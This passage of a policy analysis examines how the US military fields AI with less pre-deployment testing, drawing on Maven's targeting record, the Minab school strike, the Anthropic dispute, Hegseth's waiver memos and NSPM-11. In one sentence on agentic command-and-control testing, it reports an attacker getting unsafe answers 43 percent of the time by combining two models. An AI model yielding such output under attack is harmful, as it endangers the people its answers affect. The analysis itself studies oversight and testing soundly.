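So the Pentagon had measured the software's limits and knew that it performed worse than people. The figures do not distinguish between missing a tank and labeling a bus as a tank, though only the mislabeled bus puts civilians on a target list. They also predate the Iran war by at least two years, and the software may have improved since. Finally, they measure how well the software recognizes objects, while many targets in Iran were buildings whose purpose is hard to establish from images.

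A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates the difference. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, includes the account of a survivor named Barakat, who said that he and his two friends were farm laborers on their way home. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

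The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was to treat it as hostile. A better recognition score would not have prevented that mistake.

Maven's algorithms had reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, so US forces used them in combat within a year of the project's start. Shabibi found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm in Somalia. His companion article for The Intercept is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and US forces were attacking more often, so the rise does not show that Maven caused the deaths. The findings still weaken the claim that AI had already made targeting safer, because its supporters would need to show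 an improvement that Shabibi could not find.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) puts the death toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

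The main cause is fairly well established, although the Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-July. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to an adjacent Iranian base, and Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Washington Post (2026) confirmed through its own sources that the initial investigation pointed to the US military, and that an error on the target list was probably the cause.

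Iran had fenced the school off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. One analyst raised concerns as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating the school as a target, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a missed note that identified the site as a school.

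The most serious allegation, reported in Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting software and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", because they were in a hurry to provide targets at the start of the war. Three sources had earlier told CNN that the software repeatedly alerted users to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

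Evidence that AI chose the school is much weaker. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Klare, summarizing Central Command's preliminary assessment, writes that the school was on an "AI-generated target list", but also that AI's role is unclear. The old DIA record could also have put the school on a list that officers compiled by hand. In 1999, long before Maven existed, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had used outdated information.

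An article in Lawfare argues that the problem is the Pentagon's targeting process, whether or not it includes AI. Defense One blames speed, and contends that Maven helped officers choose targets faster than they could verify them. Speed could explain why commanders dismissed the final warnings, if CNN's sources are right, but not why the military failed to correct the record in the seven years after the analyst raised a concern. AI may therefore have contributed by making a rushed campaign of this size possible, even if it made no mistake about the school.

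Central Command has also defended the choice of location. Cooper told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Just Security agrees that the navy of the IRGC, Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, used other buildings on the block and that those buildings were lawful targets, but their presence did not make a working school a lawful target. A week after his testimony, Cooper sent his forces a memo about their duty to protect civilians, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026).

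By early July, according to Cohen, the Pentagon had not asked DIA for the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An outside general had submitted an investigation report in April, but Central Command kept it. A US official said the investigation replaced the DIA review and took longer because the failures went back years. In a July 13 letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), Democratic senators asked whether the Pentagon had enough targeting staff and technical safeguards for such a large campaign.

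The Minab failures happened when officers used the system, not during the Pentagon's review before fielding, but a realistic operational test could have revealed the danger. Testers could put 20 known schools and clinics on a practice target list, attach out-of-date records to them, and have a typical staff approve targets at wartime speed. If the software raised 20 alerts and the staff dismissed 12, commanders would know that the alerts were not enough. A test of image recognition alone would not measure how many alerts the staff dismissed.

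Some officials already worried about this kind of failure. In March 2026 The Decoder described military concerns about overreliance on AI, summed up in the phrase "The computer said to do this." Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University, said that the military was underinvesting in safeguards. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would require the systems it covers to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association. Such records would help investigators find out whether a school was targeted because of an old database, a model's suggestion or an officer's decision. The draft would also give DOT&E more testing to do, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

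### Whether Anthropic's limits acted as a check

Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. In early 2026 it refused to drop these limits when the Pentagon began requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Breaking Defense reports that the company had also questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran. The administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved to cancel its federal contracts, which the company challenged in court.

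The two limits on Claude's use did not prohibit target selection, so an officer could ask Claude to help rank targets in Iran without breaking either one, provided that a person approved the strikes. The limit on autonomous weapons could have added a second barrier alongside Directive 3000.09, but it did not fill the gap in the rules for decision-support software.

Hours before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. According to Olson, Central Command used it in the strikes anyway, because it was so deeply built into Pentagon systems that removing it would take months. A supplier that objected to a particular operation would have had the same difficulty stopping the use of its software, and might not have known about the operation.

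The government in effect holds that the chain of command decides which lawful uses to make of the software. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that try to restrict how the government uses their AI, and allows narrow waivers. The democratic argument for this is that commanders answer to elected leaders, while a company's executives do not. A supplier that could forbid certain missions might withdraw its software in the middle of a war.

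But software can be too unreliable for a lawful use. Ranking military targets with a language model may be lawful, yet commanders still need to know how often the model gets a ranking wrong. A supplier can help by disclosing known weaknesses and the conditions in which it tested the model. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen". The memorandum itself calls for testing and evaluation.

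The dispute also created a practical need for new tests. Klare reports that the Pentagon recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role. A different language model may summarize the same intelligence differently or miss different warnings, so test results for Claude would not apply to its replacement. Directive 3000.09 would require new tests if the model were part of an autonomous weapon, but it does not require them for a model that helps officers choose targets.

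## Pentagon orders of 2025 and 2026 to remove review steps that slow fielding

Most US checks on military AI are Pentagon policy, so a defense secretary can change them by signing a memo. Pete Hegseth did this several times in 2025 and 2026. His orders let colonels approve small drones, gave a board the power to waive internal rules that slow AI, and made officials explain in writing why they had refused a counter-drone system. Unlike the urgent-needs process, which loosens checks for one product a commander has requested, Hegseth's orders apply to whole classes of products, and his drone and AI memos have no end date.

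### Small drones that a colonel can approve

In July 2025 Hegseth loosened the rules for drones weighing up to 55 pounds. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), set a goal of giving every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. He argued that adversaries build millions of such drones a year while red tape kept US units from getting them, and that "our major risk is risk-avoidance".

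A colonel or Navy captain may now buy, test and train with a small drone and grant its authorization to operate, as long as the drone stays off Pentagon networks. The drone can be a commercial product, a laboratory prototype or something troops built. After testing, the first general, admiral or senior civilian executive in the chain of command can approve a large purchase. In the urgent-needs process, an official of that rank can only certify the request.

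Hegseth also rescinded two memos that restricted drone purchases. A military official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo* (2025) considered them burdensome and, in some cases, stricter than the law required. The memos mainly concerned foreign-made drones and how units could pay for small ones, so rescinding them did not affect any test of drone performance.

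Other changes in Hegseth's memo did affect review before fielding. The memo exempts small drones, with few exceptions, from airworthiness rules and from material release, the process by which the Army confirms that equipment is safe and ready to issue. Boards that decide whether a unit may arm a drone must answer within 30 days, and battery certification should take no more than a week. The memo does not mention legal weapons review or Directive 3000.09, so both still apply.

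The memo's plan for software matters most for AI. It calls for units to record data every day so that developers can retrain their models every night, and for troops to be able to install an update within hours. Before installation, each update must pass an automated cybersecurity check and get a commander's authorization. Neither step tests whether the retrained model makes more errors than the previous version, such as mistaking tractors for armored vehicles.

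Directive 3000.09 requires further testing when developers change a weapon after its first operational test. A drone whose recognition model is retrained every night could have 30 versions in a month, far too many for field trials. Testers could instead check each version against a fixed set of labeled pictures before anyone installs it. The memo does not require this check, but a service that sent untested updates to an armed drone would be ignoring the directive.

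The memo restricts autonomy more tightly, allowing colonels to test autonomous small drones only if the drones are non-lethal and only in controlled environments. Under this authority, a colonel could buy the imagined drone with pick mode but could not test an armed version in search mode.

The memo also required the services to designate at least three national ranges for drone training and to remove unnecessary restrictions on airspace and radio frequencies. This could ease the shortage of test sites that had slowed Replicator. But Hegseth wanted contracting officers and program executives rated on "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness". An official who delays a drone to fix a software fault may therefore get a worse rating than one who ships it with the fault.

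### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth extended this approach to AI in general on January 9, 2026, seven weeks before the war with Iran. The Pentagon's strategy memo, issued under its secondary name (Department of War, 2026), calls for an "AI-first" force and starts seven projects, including Swarm Forge and a network of AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. It gives each project one accountable leader and six months to hold a demonstration for its first users.

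Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", the memo lists obstacles that the department must eliminate, including data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. Under the memo, officials should judge trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

The memo treats testing as the same kind of problem as slow hiring. The Pentagon only loses time when a job stays vacant for six months, but during a six-month test it may learn that a recognition model fails in fog. The department should cut redundant or badly planned tests, but the memo gives no way to distinguish them from tests that reveal something new.

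Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system pursues the goals its makers intended, and in that sense Hegseth would be accepting AI that sometimes does what nobody wanted. He may instead have meant agreement among Pentagon offices, in which case he would be accepting some internal confusion.

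The projects' monthly reports must show how quickly they deploy AI. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must also measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and project funding will depend largely on these measurements. The memo does not require an error rate. Officers might use a targeting program heavily because it is fast, and it would then score well even if one in ten of its suggestions was wrong.

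Hegseth made the Pentagon's case in a speech at SpaceX, which Lopez covered in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He argued that speed decides the competition, so a late approval or an unfinished test is an operational risk as well as a bureaucratic nuisance. He is right that delay does harm that a testing office may never see. Accident reports won't show that troops went without a good tool for a year because nobody had processed its paperwork.

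### What the Barrier Removal Board can waive

Under the January memo, the under secretary for research and engineering sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements". Hegseth called it a "SWAT team" in his speech and said it could take obstacles to the deputy secretary.

The memo does not list the requirements the board may waive. The board's power comes from the defense secretary, so it can waive only what he could waive himself. The table applies this limit to the main checks.

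| Requirement | Where it comes from | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of major programs | Statute | No |
| Notice to Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Statute | No |
| The law of war | Treaties and custom | No |
| Testing of AI under NSPM-11 | Presidential order | No, but the order does not say how much testing |
| Security of military networks | Statute, with Pentagon procedures | Only the procedures |
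| Pentagon rules on how to test AI | Pentagon policy | Probably |
| Legal weapons review | Pentagon policy | Unclear |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon policy with its own waiver | Unclear |

The last two are the most important for weapons. On a broad reading, the board can waive both because they are internal policies. A narrower reading is more convincing for the senior review. Directive 3000.09 names the deputy secretary as the official who may waive that review, and a general sentence about barriers is weak authority for overriding the directive. The board would more likely pass such a case to the deputy secretary than waive the review itself. It could also claim the power to drop a legal weapons review, but troops would still have to obey the law of war when they used the weapon.

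The defense act signed on December 18, 2025, three weeks before the memo, added to the Pentagon's statutory duties. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the act's AI provisions. The Pentagon had to form a team by June 2026 to assess AI models and write standards for their performance, testing, security and ethical use. It also had to adopt a policy on protecting AI from attacks such as tampering with a model. A review of AI security was due to reach Congress by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

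The board cannot cancel these duties, but it might be able to excuse a particular program from the resulting standards. Courtney's summary describes a duty to write a testing framework. That duty may not require every model to pass the framework's tests before fielding.

The under secretary who sets up the board is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. A second memo of January 9, described in Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), put the Pentagon's innovation offices under the same person. According to Defense One (2026), these include the Defense Innovation Unit and the office of the chief digital and AI officer. One official therefore supervises people who buy AI, people who advise on its safety and a board that can waive the rules for it.

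Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specializes in federal procurement, told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo does not mention compensating controls (substitute safeguards) for these waivers. If the board waived a winter trial for the imagined drone, for example, it could forbid units to use the drone in snow until the trial took place. Without such a condition, the unit takes on the risk that the trial would have measured.

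The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any waiver by the board. The lack of announcements is weak evidence of how often the board has used its power, because the memo does not require it to publish its decisions or report them to Congress. The statute on waivers covers only Directive 3000.09, so the board could waive an ordinary testing rule without disclosing it outside the Pentagon. The board may also affect decisions without issuing waivers, because a security official who expects it to overrule a refusal may approve the software.

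### New models within 30 days

The January memo requires the latest commercial AI models to be available to troops within 30 days of public release. Hegseth reasoned that models are improving too fast for the department to rely on ones that are months or years old. Speed of delivery is to be a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that needs more time to prepare a military version could lose business.

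Courtney found that authorizations to operate routinely take three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The Army may need separate authorizations for the same program on an office network and on a device in the field. The Barrier Removal Board can intervene when a model's approval stalls, but Courtney notes that it works case by case and does not create a standing process for approving new models.

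Some of this delay comes from repeated work. In Courtney's example, the Air Force certifies software that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers do not even have to look at the Air Force's evidence. Courtney proposes joint standards and several levels of certification, so that one service could build on another's results. The Navy would still have to test what differs, such as the effect of salt and vibration at sea.

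Whether 30 days is enough depends on what testers have prepared before the model comes out. Suppose officers use a language model to summarize intelligence on possible targets. Testers could keep 500 old target files, 50 of which contain a note that the building is now a school or clinic, and count how many of those notes each new model leaves out. Preparing the files might take months, but testing a model on them would take about a day. Finding out whether tired officers notice the warnings would take longer, because that requires an exercise with real staff.

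Tillipman called the 30-day expectation "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing frameworks. An old model is not necessarily safer than a new one, and a better model may well make fewer mistakes. The deadline is flawed because it starts on the day a company releases a model, whether the department will use that model to draft emails or to rank targets.

### "Any lawful use" and a new meaning for "responsible AI"

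The memo gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth wanted models free from company policies that might limit lawful military uses, a demand that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

The clause also affects testing. A company may restrict a use because it objects to that use, or because it has not tested the model for that purpose and doubts the model would work. Once the Pentagon has bought the right to every lawful use, its own staff must find out where the model is unreliable. This division of labor is reasonable if the government has enough testers and contract specialists.

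Tillipman doubts that it does. She argues that the memo makes governance a negotiable exception rather than a baseline, while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the workforce that would have to negotiate. The urgent-needs rules also let officials depart from normal testing, but only after someone shows an urgent need. Under the January memo, a requirement can become a candidate for a waiver just because it slows fielding.

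Hegseth also changed the standard for judging AI. In his speech he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities", used securely and within the law, and said the days of "equitable AI" were over. The memo rejects models with "ideological tuning" and gives the chief digital and AI officer 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity.

This definition openly drops "equitable", one of the five principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and does not mention three others, that AI should be traceable, reliable and governable. Yet the unintended bias that the "equitable" principle was meant to reduce can be a purely technical fault. For example, a recognition model trained mostly on pictures of European farms might misidentify farm vehicles in Iraq. Testing whether a chatbot answers political questions neutrally would not reveal this fault.

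The January memo does not repeal the five principles, and Directive 3000.09 still applies them to weapons. But the memo orders the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. A program manager could therefore find one standard in the directive and a looser one in the secretary's speech. Since December 2025, Congress has required the new testing framework to include principles for the ethical use of AI, so Hegseth cannot eliminate such principles entirely.

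Another part of the Pentagon has kept several of the older ideas. The instruction on mission software that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. According to Harper, it also requires Pentagon components to verify that an AI-enabled capability meets its performance benchmarks before deployment, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Software teams must record which models and important datasets they used, which is much of what "traceable" meant. The instruction also calls for tools that detect "unintended bias".

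So Hegseth's strategy did not remove every check from Pentagon policy. But each component sets the risk requirements for its own AI and could set them low under pressure to deliver. The instruction is also a non-statutory requirement, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of it.

### Counter-drone systems and the "risk of inaction"

In autumn 2026 Hegseth turned to the weapons and jammers that protect US bases from drones. Unauthorized drones had been flying over military sites more often, sometimes reportedly in coordinated swarms. Some of these base defenses could be exempt from the senior review, so the other checks matter more.

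The memo, dated September 28, requires reviewers to treat any delay in handling a request as an operational risk, Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), an official who refuses a request must document the reason and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The announcement also says that the requester notifies the defense secretary's office if the official does not act within 30 days.

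Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on November 5. It instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

These rules shift the burden of proof to officials who want more testing. Suppose a base commander wants an interceptor whose software distinguishes drones from birds and light aircraft. The company has tested it only in clear weather, and a safety official wants two more weeks of tests in fog. Traditionally, the commander had to convince the official that the interceptor was ready, but now the official has to justify the two-week delay, which will be recorded as a risk to the base.

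The pressure favors approval because a report on a delay is due immediately, while the published accounts mention no equivalent form for the risk of approving. If the official approves the interceptor and it later hits a light aircraft, investigators will look into the approval, but that is a distant possibility. An official could easily give in to the pressure, even with good reasons to wait.

Written reasons for a refusal are still better than none, because the commander can see what evidence is missing and the task force can find out whether several bases are waiting for the same test. The memo would be more balanced if it also required officials to record the main uncertainty behind each approval and later check whether it had caused harm.

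The memo still requires some evidence for approval. Officials may grant interim or conditional approvals when testing shows that the risk is low or manageable, and the faster network authorization, in days or weeks instead of months, is for systems already tested and validated. The services should not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible for a jammer mounted on a different truck. For recognition software, someone has to decide whether an update is a material change, and the deadlines give everyone involved a reason to decide that it is not.

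Hegseth shortened legal review but kept it mandatory wherever existing rules require it. Lawyers should generally finish within ten days of receiving the necessary information. A lawyer who has no figures on how often the interceptor mistakes light aircraft for drones can therefore ask for them before the ten days begin. The services must also share completed reviews, which saves work when two bases want the same weapon. But a review for a desert range would be a poor guide for a base beside a busy airport, where the danger to other aircraft is different.

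The September version gave a deputy general counsel a part in coordinating a "fielding review" and receiving completed legal reviews. The corrected November version removes that role and routes the completed reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal advisor. The change may only reflect a reorganization, and the Pentagon did not immediately explain it to Vincent. But the reviews now pass through a task force whose job is to get counter-drone systems to bases quickly.

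Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, a spokesperson for the task force, defended the memo as a way to remove barriers to "lawful, safe, and effective" operations. The memo does not change the rules on when bases may use these weapons or authorize anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

Two other efforts could provide some outside scrutiny. In April 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a study of how the services follow the task force's guidance on testing, buying and using these systems (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026). In November five federal departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment (Singsit, *US agencies form 'whole-of-government' pact to counter drone threats*, 2026).

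### Fewer people to oversee testing

While speeding up approvals, Hegseth reduced the office that supervises operational testing (DOT&E). In May 2025 he ordered it to shrink from about 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, well under 0.1 percent of the defense budget. Hegseth said the cut removed redundant work and functions that no statute required.

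The fiscal year 2027 budget proposal would go further and cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, though Congress decides the final amount.

The military services run the tests, so the staff cuts do not by themselves cancel any. They do leave fewer people outside the services who can read a test plan, attend the trial and object. The best available measure of the effect comes from the Government Accountability Office, which found that DOT&E monitored only about one in seven programs on one fast purchasing route. The finding does not show how many of the other programs use AI, or how many of them DOT&E would have monitored with its former staff.

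The loss probably matters more for AI than for trucks. DOT&E wrote the Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems, which Courtney quotes. The manual requires the government to test a model on data "independent of the contractor's training data". A model trained on the test pictures can score very well and still fail on new ones. Someone has to check that the training and test data are separate, which takes access to the company's data and specialists who know what to look for.

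DOT&E needed the same kind of attention to insist on larger explosive charges in the MRAP tests. For a recognition drone, it would similarly have to insist on adding tractors and ambulances to a test that the program office had planned with only tanks. A smaller office can still publish the manual, but it will miss more of the tests in which a service ignores the manual.

### What NSPM-11 keeps and drops

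On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced the government's general policy on AI in national security with NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had issued in October 2024, and its accompanying guidance.

| Subject | Biden memorandum and guidance | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Adopt AI under common safeguards | Adopt AI faster, with assurance |
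| Tests of leading commercial models | Voluntary, through a civilian standards body | National security agencies develop their own methods |
| Forbidden uses | A detailed list | Censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Minimum practices, including testing and human oversight | A new governance policy, due within 90 days |
| Responsibility | Agencies and their AI officers | Commanders and agency heads |
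| Companies that restrict government use | No general penalty | Loss of contracts after a repeated pattern |

The minimum practices are the biggest loss for pre-fielding review, at least until they are replaced. NSPM-11 calls for a new policy that resembles the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require testing high-impact AI before deployment, so the new policy could restore much of what the president rescinded, depending on how closely it follows them. Part of the policy will be in a classified annex.

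NSPM-11 requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" and says AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robust AI keeps working in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", and controllable AI lets people monitor the results and correct them. For the imagined drone, the robustness requirement would mean testing the software in snow even if its maker had designed it for summer. As written, these requirements are stricter than Hegseth's January definition of responsible AI.

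The memorandum gave agencies until October 3 to submit standard testing methods for review by White House officials. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if money is available. The agencies must publish their methods only "where appropriate", so the public may never see the tests a model has to pass.

One rule written with the Anthropic dispute in mind could make test results more reliable. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a model that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An unannounced update can invalidate earlier tests. If the company needs approval first, testers have a chance to check the new version.

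In NSPM-11, the president set stricter limits on waivers than Hegseth had in January. An agency may keep working with a company that restricts military use only through an exception that lasts no more than a year. The agency's head must report each exception to the White House in writing within 30 days. Hegseth's memo sets no end date for the Barrier Removal Board's waivers of testing rules and doesn't require the board to report them.

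Commentators disagree about how much NSPM-11 changes. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, argues that the memorandum marks a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center dismisses the memorandum's promises about constitutional rights and privacy as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

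Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". Project Maven's founder, Jack Shanahan, despite his warning about speed without testing, did not consider the memorandum a dramatic break either and thought it emphasized the right things about testing and control. Both men had reasons to defend the earlier policy, which makes their mild reaction more persuasive.

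Horowitz developed his view in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations assessment he wrote with Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency. Horowitz approves of making commanders accountable for how they use AI, but sees a gap between the memo's text and what people expect the administration to do with it. Nguyen reads the memo, NSPM-11, as requiring speed and safeguards together. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to fund independent evaluation.

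Horowitz's argument applies well to NSPM-11, which sets fairly demanding testing requirements, but less well to Hegseth's January memo, which lists testing among the blockers and lets a board waive the Pentagon's internal testing rules. NSPM-11 outranks the memo because it comes from the president, and it requires Hegseth to bring Pentagon policies into line with it. If the new policies specify which tests a system must pass before fielding, the board will have less room to grant waivers. If they only repeat that testing should be rigorous, a program could claim to comply after a two-day trial.

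## When fielding with less review is justified

Hegseth's orders are based on the assumption that waiting for tests can lead to more deaths than the tests prevent. That is sometimes true, depending on how many people would die during the wait and what faults the tests would find.

### What delay costs

If an interceptor drone could stop some of the Shaheds that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, then people it could have saved die during every month of testing, and their deaths won't appear in any accident report.

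The enemy also adapts during the wait. In Ukraine, each side takes an average of six weeks to counter the other's new technology, according to a French parliamentary analysis cited in The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026). Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the research organization CNA, estimated two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Janis Kazocins, a former security adviser to Latvia's president, said that when Ukrainian forces learned to detect Russian drones by sound and shoot them down with heavy machine guns, the Russians flew the drones 400 meters higher, out of range. A four-month review would last almost three of these six-week cycles.

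However, the six weeks start when the enemy first encounters a weapon, so a review before its first use takes none of that time. The argument for less review is stronger for updates to equipment already in combat. If Russian units change their camouflage and developers retrain a recognition model in response, a four-month test would keep the model permanently behind. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founder, warned that AI without regular updates will "go stale" and become worse than no AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

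A whole type of equipment can lose its value too. Drones guided by fiber-optic cable made jammers less useful in 2024. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, write that these drones made the race between drones and jammers obsolete, which is too strong, since Ukrainian units still need terminal guidance to get past jammers. But an army that spent 2024 testing a new jammer might have received it when many of the drones overhead no longer used radio.

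Russia has made quick combat trials part of its drone production. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia tests modifications to its Shahed-type drones in attacks, standardizes those that work and drops the rest, all within weeks. This approach suits a change such as a new antenna, because if the antenna fails, usually only the drone is lost.

### What review prevents

Copies of a program make the same mistake at the same moment, which two pilots rarely do. If a recognition model mistakes one make of tractor for an armored vehicle, every drone using that model will do so wherever farmers use that tractor, until someone notices.

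The danger grows when different products share a model. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see how well they suit AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without detailed instructions. They warn that systems in a fleet built on one or two large general-purpose models can fail together, which a test of a single system cannot reveal. Combining models can also create new faults. In one experiment they cite, an attacker got unsafe answers 43 percent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it is a reason to test a finished product even when its parts have passed separately.

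Engineers can withdraw a bad update within hours, but they cannot undo a strike on civilians or friendly troops. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), a Defense Science Board task force later found that the crews had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions failed. The case supports testing the crew and the software together, not just testing for longer.

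Troops may also refuse to use what they do not trust. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits nobody has explained. Both men used to run DOT&E, the office whose cuts they criticize, but other evidence supports them. Air combat software that had beaten a human pilot in a simulator later flew in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security said the pilots kept switching it off because of the unusual maneuvers that had excited its developers.

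Troops may also accept new systems readily. Ukrainian units have accepted many lightly tested drones, and Israeli officers said they approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds. Troops who trust bad software too much endanger civilians more than troops who don't use it. Good test results help with both distrust and excessive trust, because crews can use them to judge when to rely on the software and when to check it.

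### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a system would save *b* lives a month and its review would take *m* months. Finding faults in the review would prevent an average of *d* deaths over the system's life. Waiting for the review would lose *b* × *m* lives, so fielding at once is better when *b* × *m* exceeds *d*. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose a country under attack has a new drone that would save 50 of its soldiers a month. A full review would take four months and find faults that would otherwise kill 60 people. The country should not wait for the full review, because 200 soldiers (50 × 4) whom the drone would have saved would die in the meantime, more than the 60 people the review would save.

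Delaying the drone for a two-week test would lead to 25 deaths. If the test found the faults responsible for half of the 60 deaths, it would prevent 30, which is slightly better than no test. Completing the rest of the review would lead to another 175 deaths and prevent the other 30, so the army should field the drone after two weeks.

The army could also field the drone at once but, until the four-month review is complete, use it only in open country that civilians have left. Suppose this saves 40 of the 50 lives a month. Over the four months, 10 × 4 = 40 people die whom unrestricted use would have saved, and faults kill perhaps 5 people before engineers correct them.

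| Choice | Lives lost by waiting | Deaths from faults the review would find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review first | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Field everywhere at once | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Two-week test, then field | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Field at once in open country only, during the review | 40 | 5 | 45 |

The last three totals are so close that small changes would reorder them. If the two-week test prevented only 20 deaths, for example, it would be worse than no test. The full review remains by far the worst choice unless the drone saves many fewer lives or the faults are much deadlier.

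Suppose a country at peace has the same drone. Waiting leads to deaths only if a war starts during the four-month review, but an undiscovered fault can kill people in a war at any time during the drone's service. At a 3 percent chance of war a year, the chance over four months is about 1 percent. If a war began halfway through the review, waiting the remaining two months would lead to 100 deaths, so the average toll of waiting is one death. Over ten years of service the chance of war is about 26 percent, and the average toll from the faults is 0.26 × 60, or about 16 deaths, so the country should finish the review.

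The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows *d* before testing. Managers in a hurry can assume that a system has few faults and conclude that they need not look for them. A short test is valuable partly because it replaces this assumption with a measurement. An average can also obscure a small chance of disaster. A 1 percent chance of 6,000 deaths also averages 60, but a government might reasonably refuse to take that risk.

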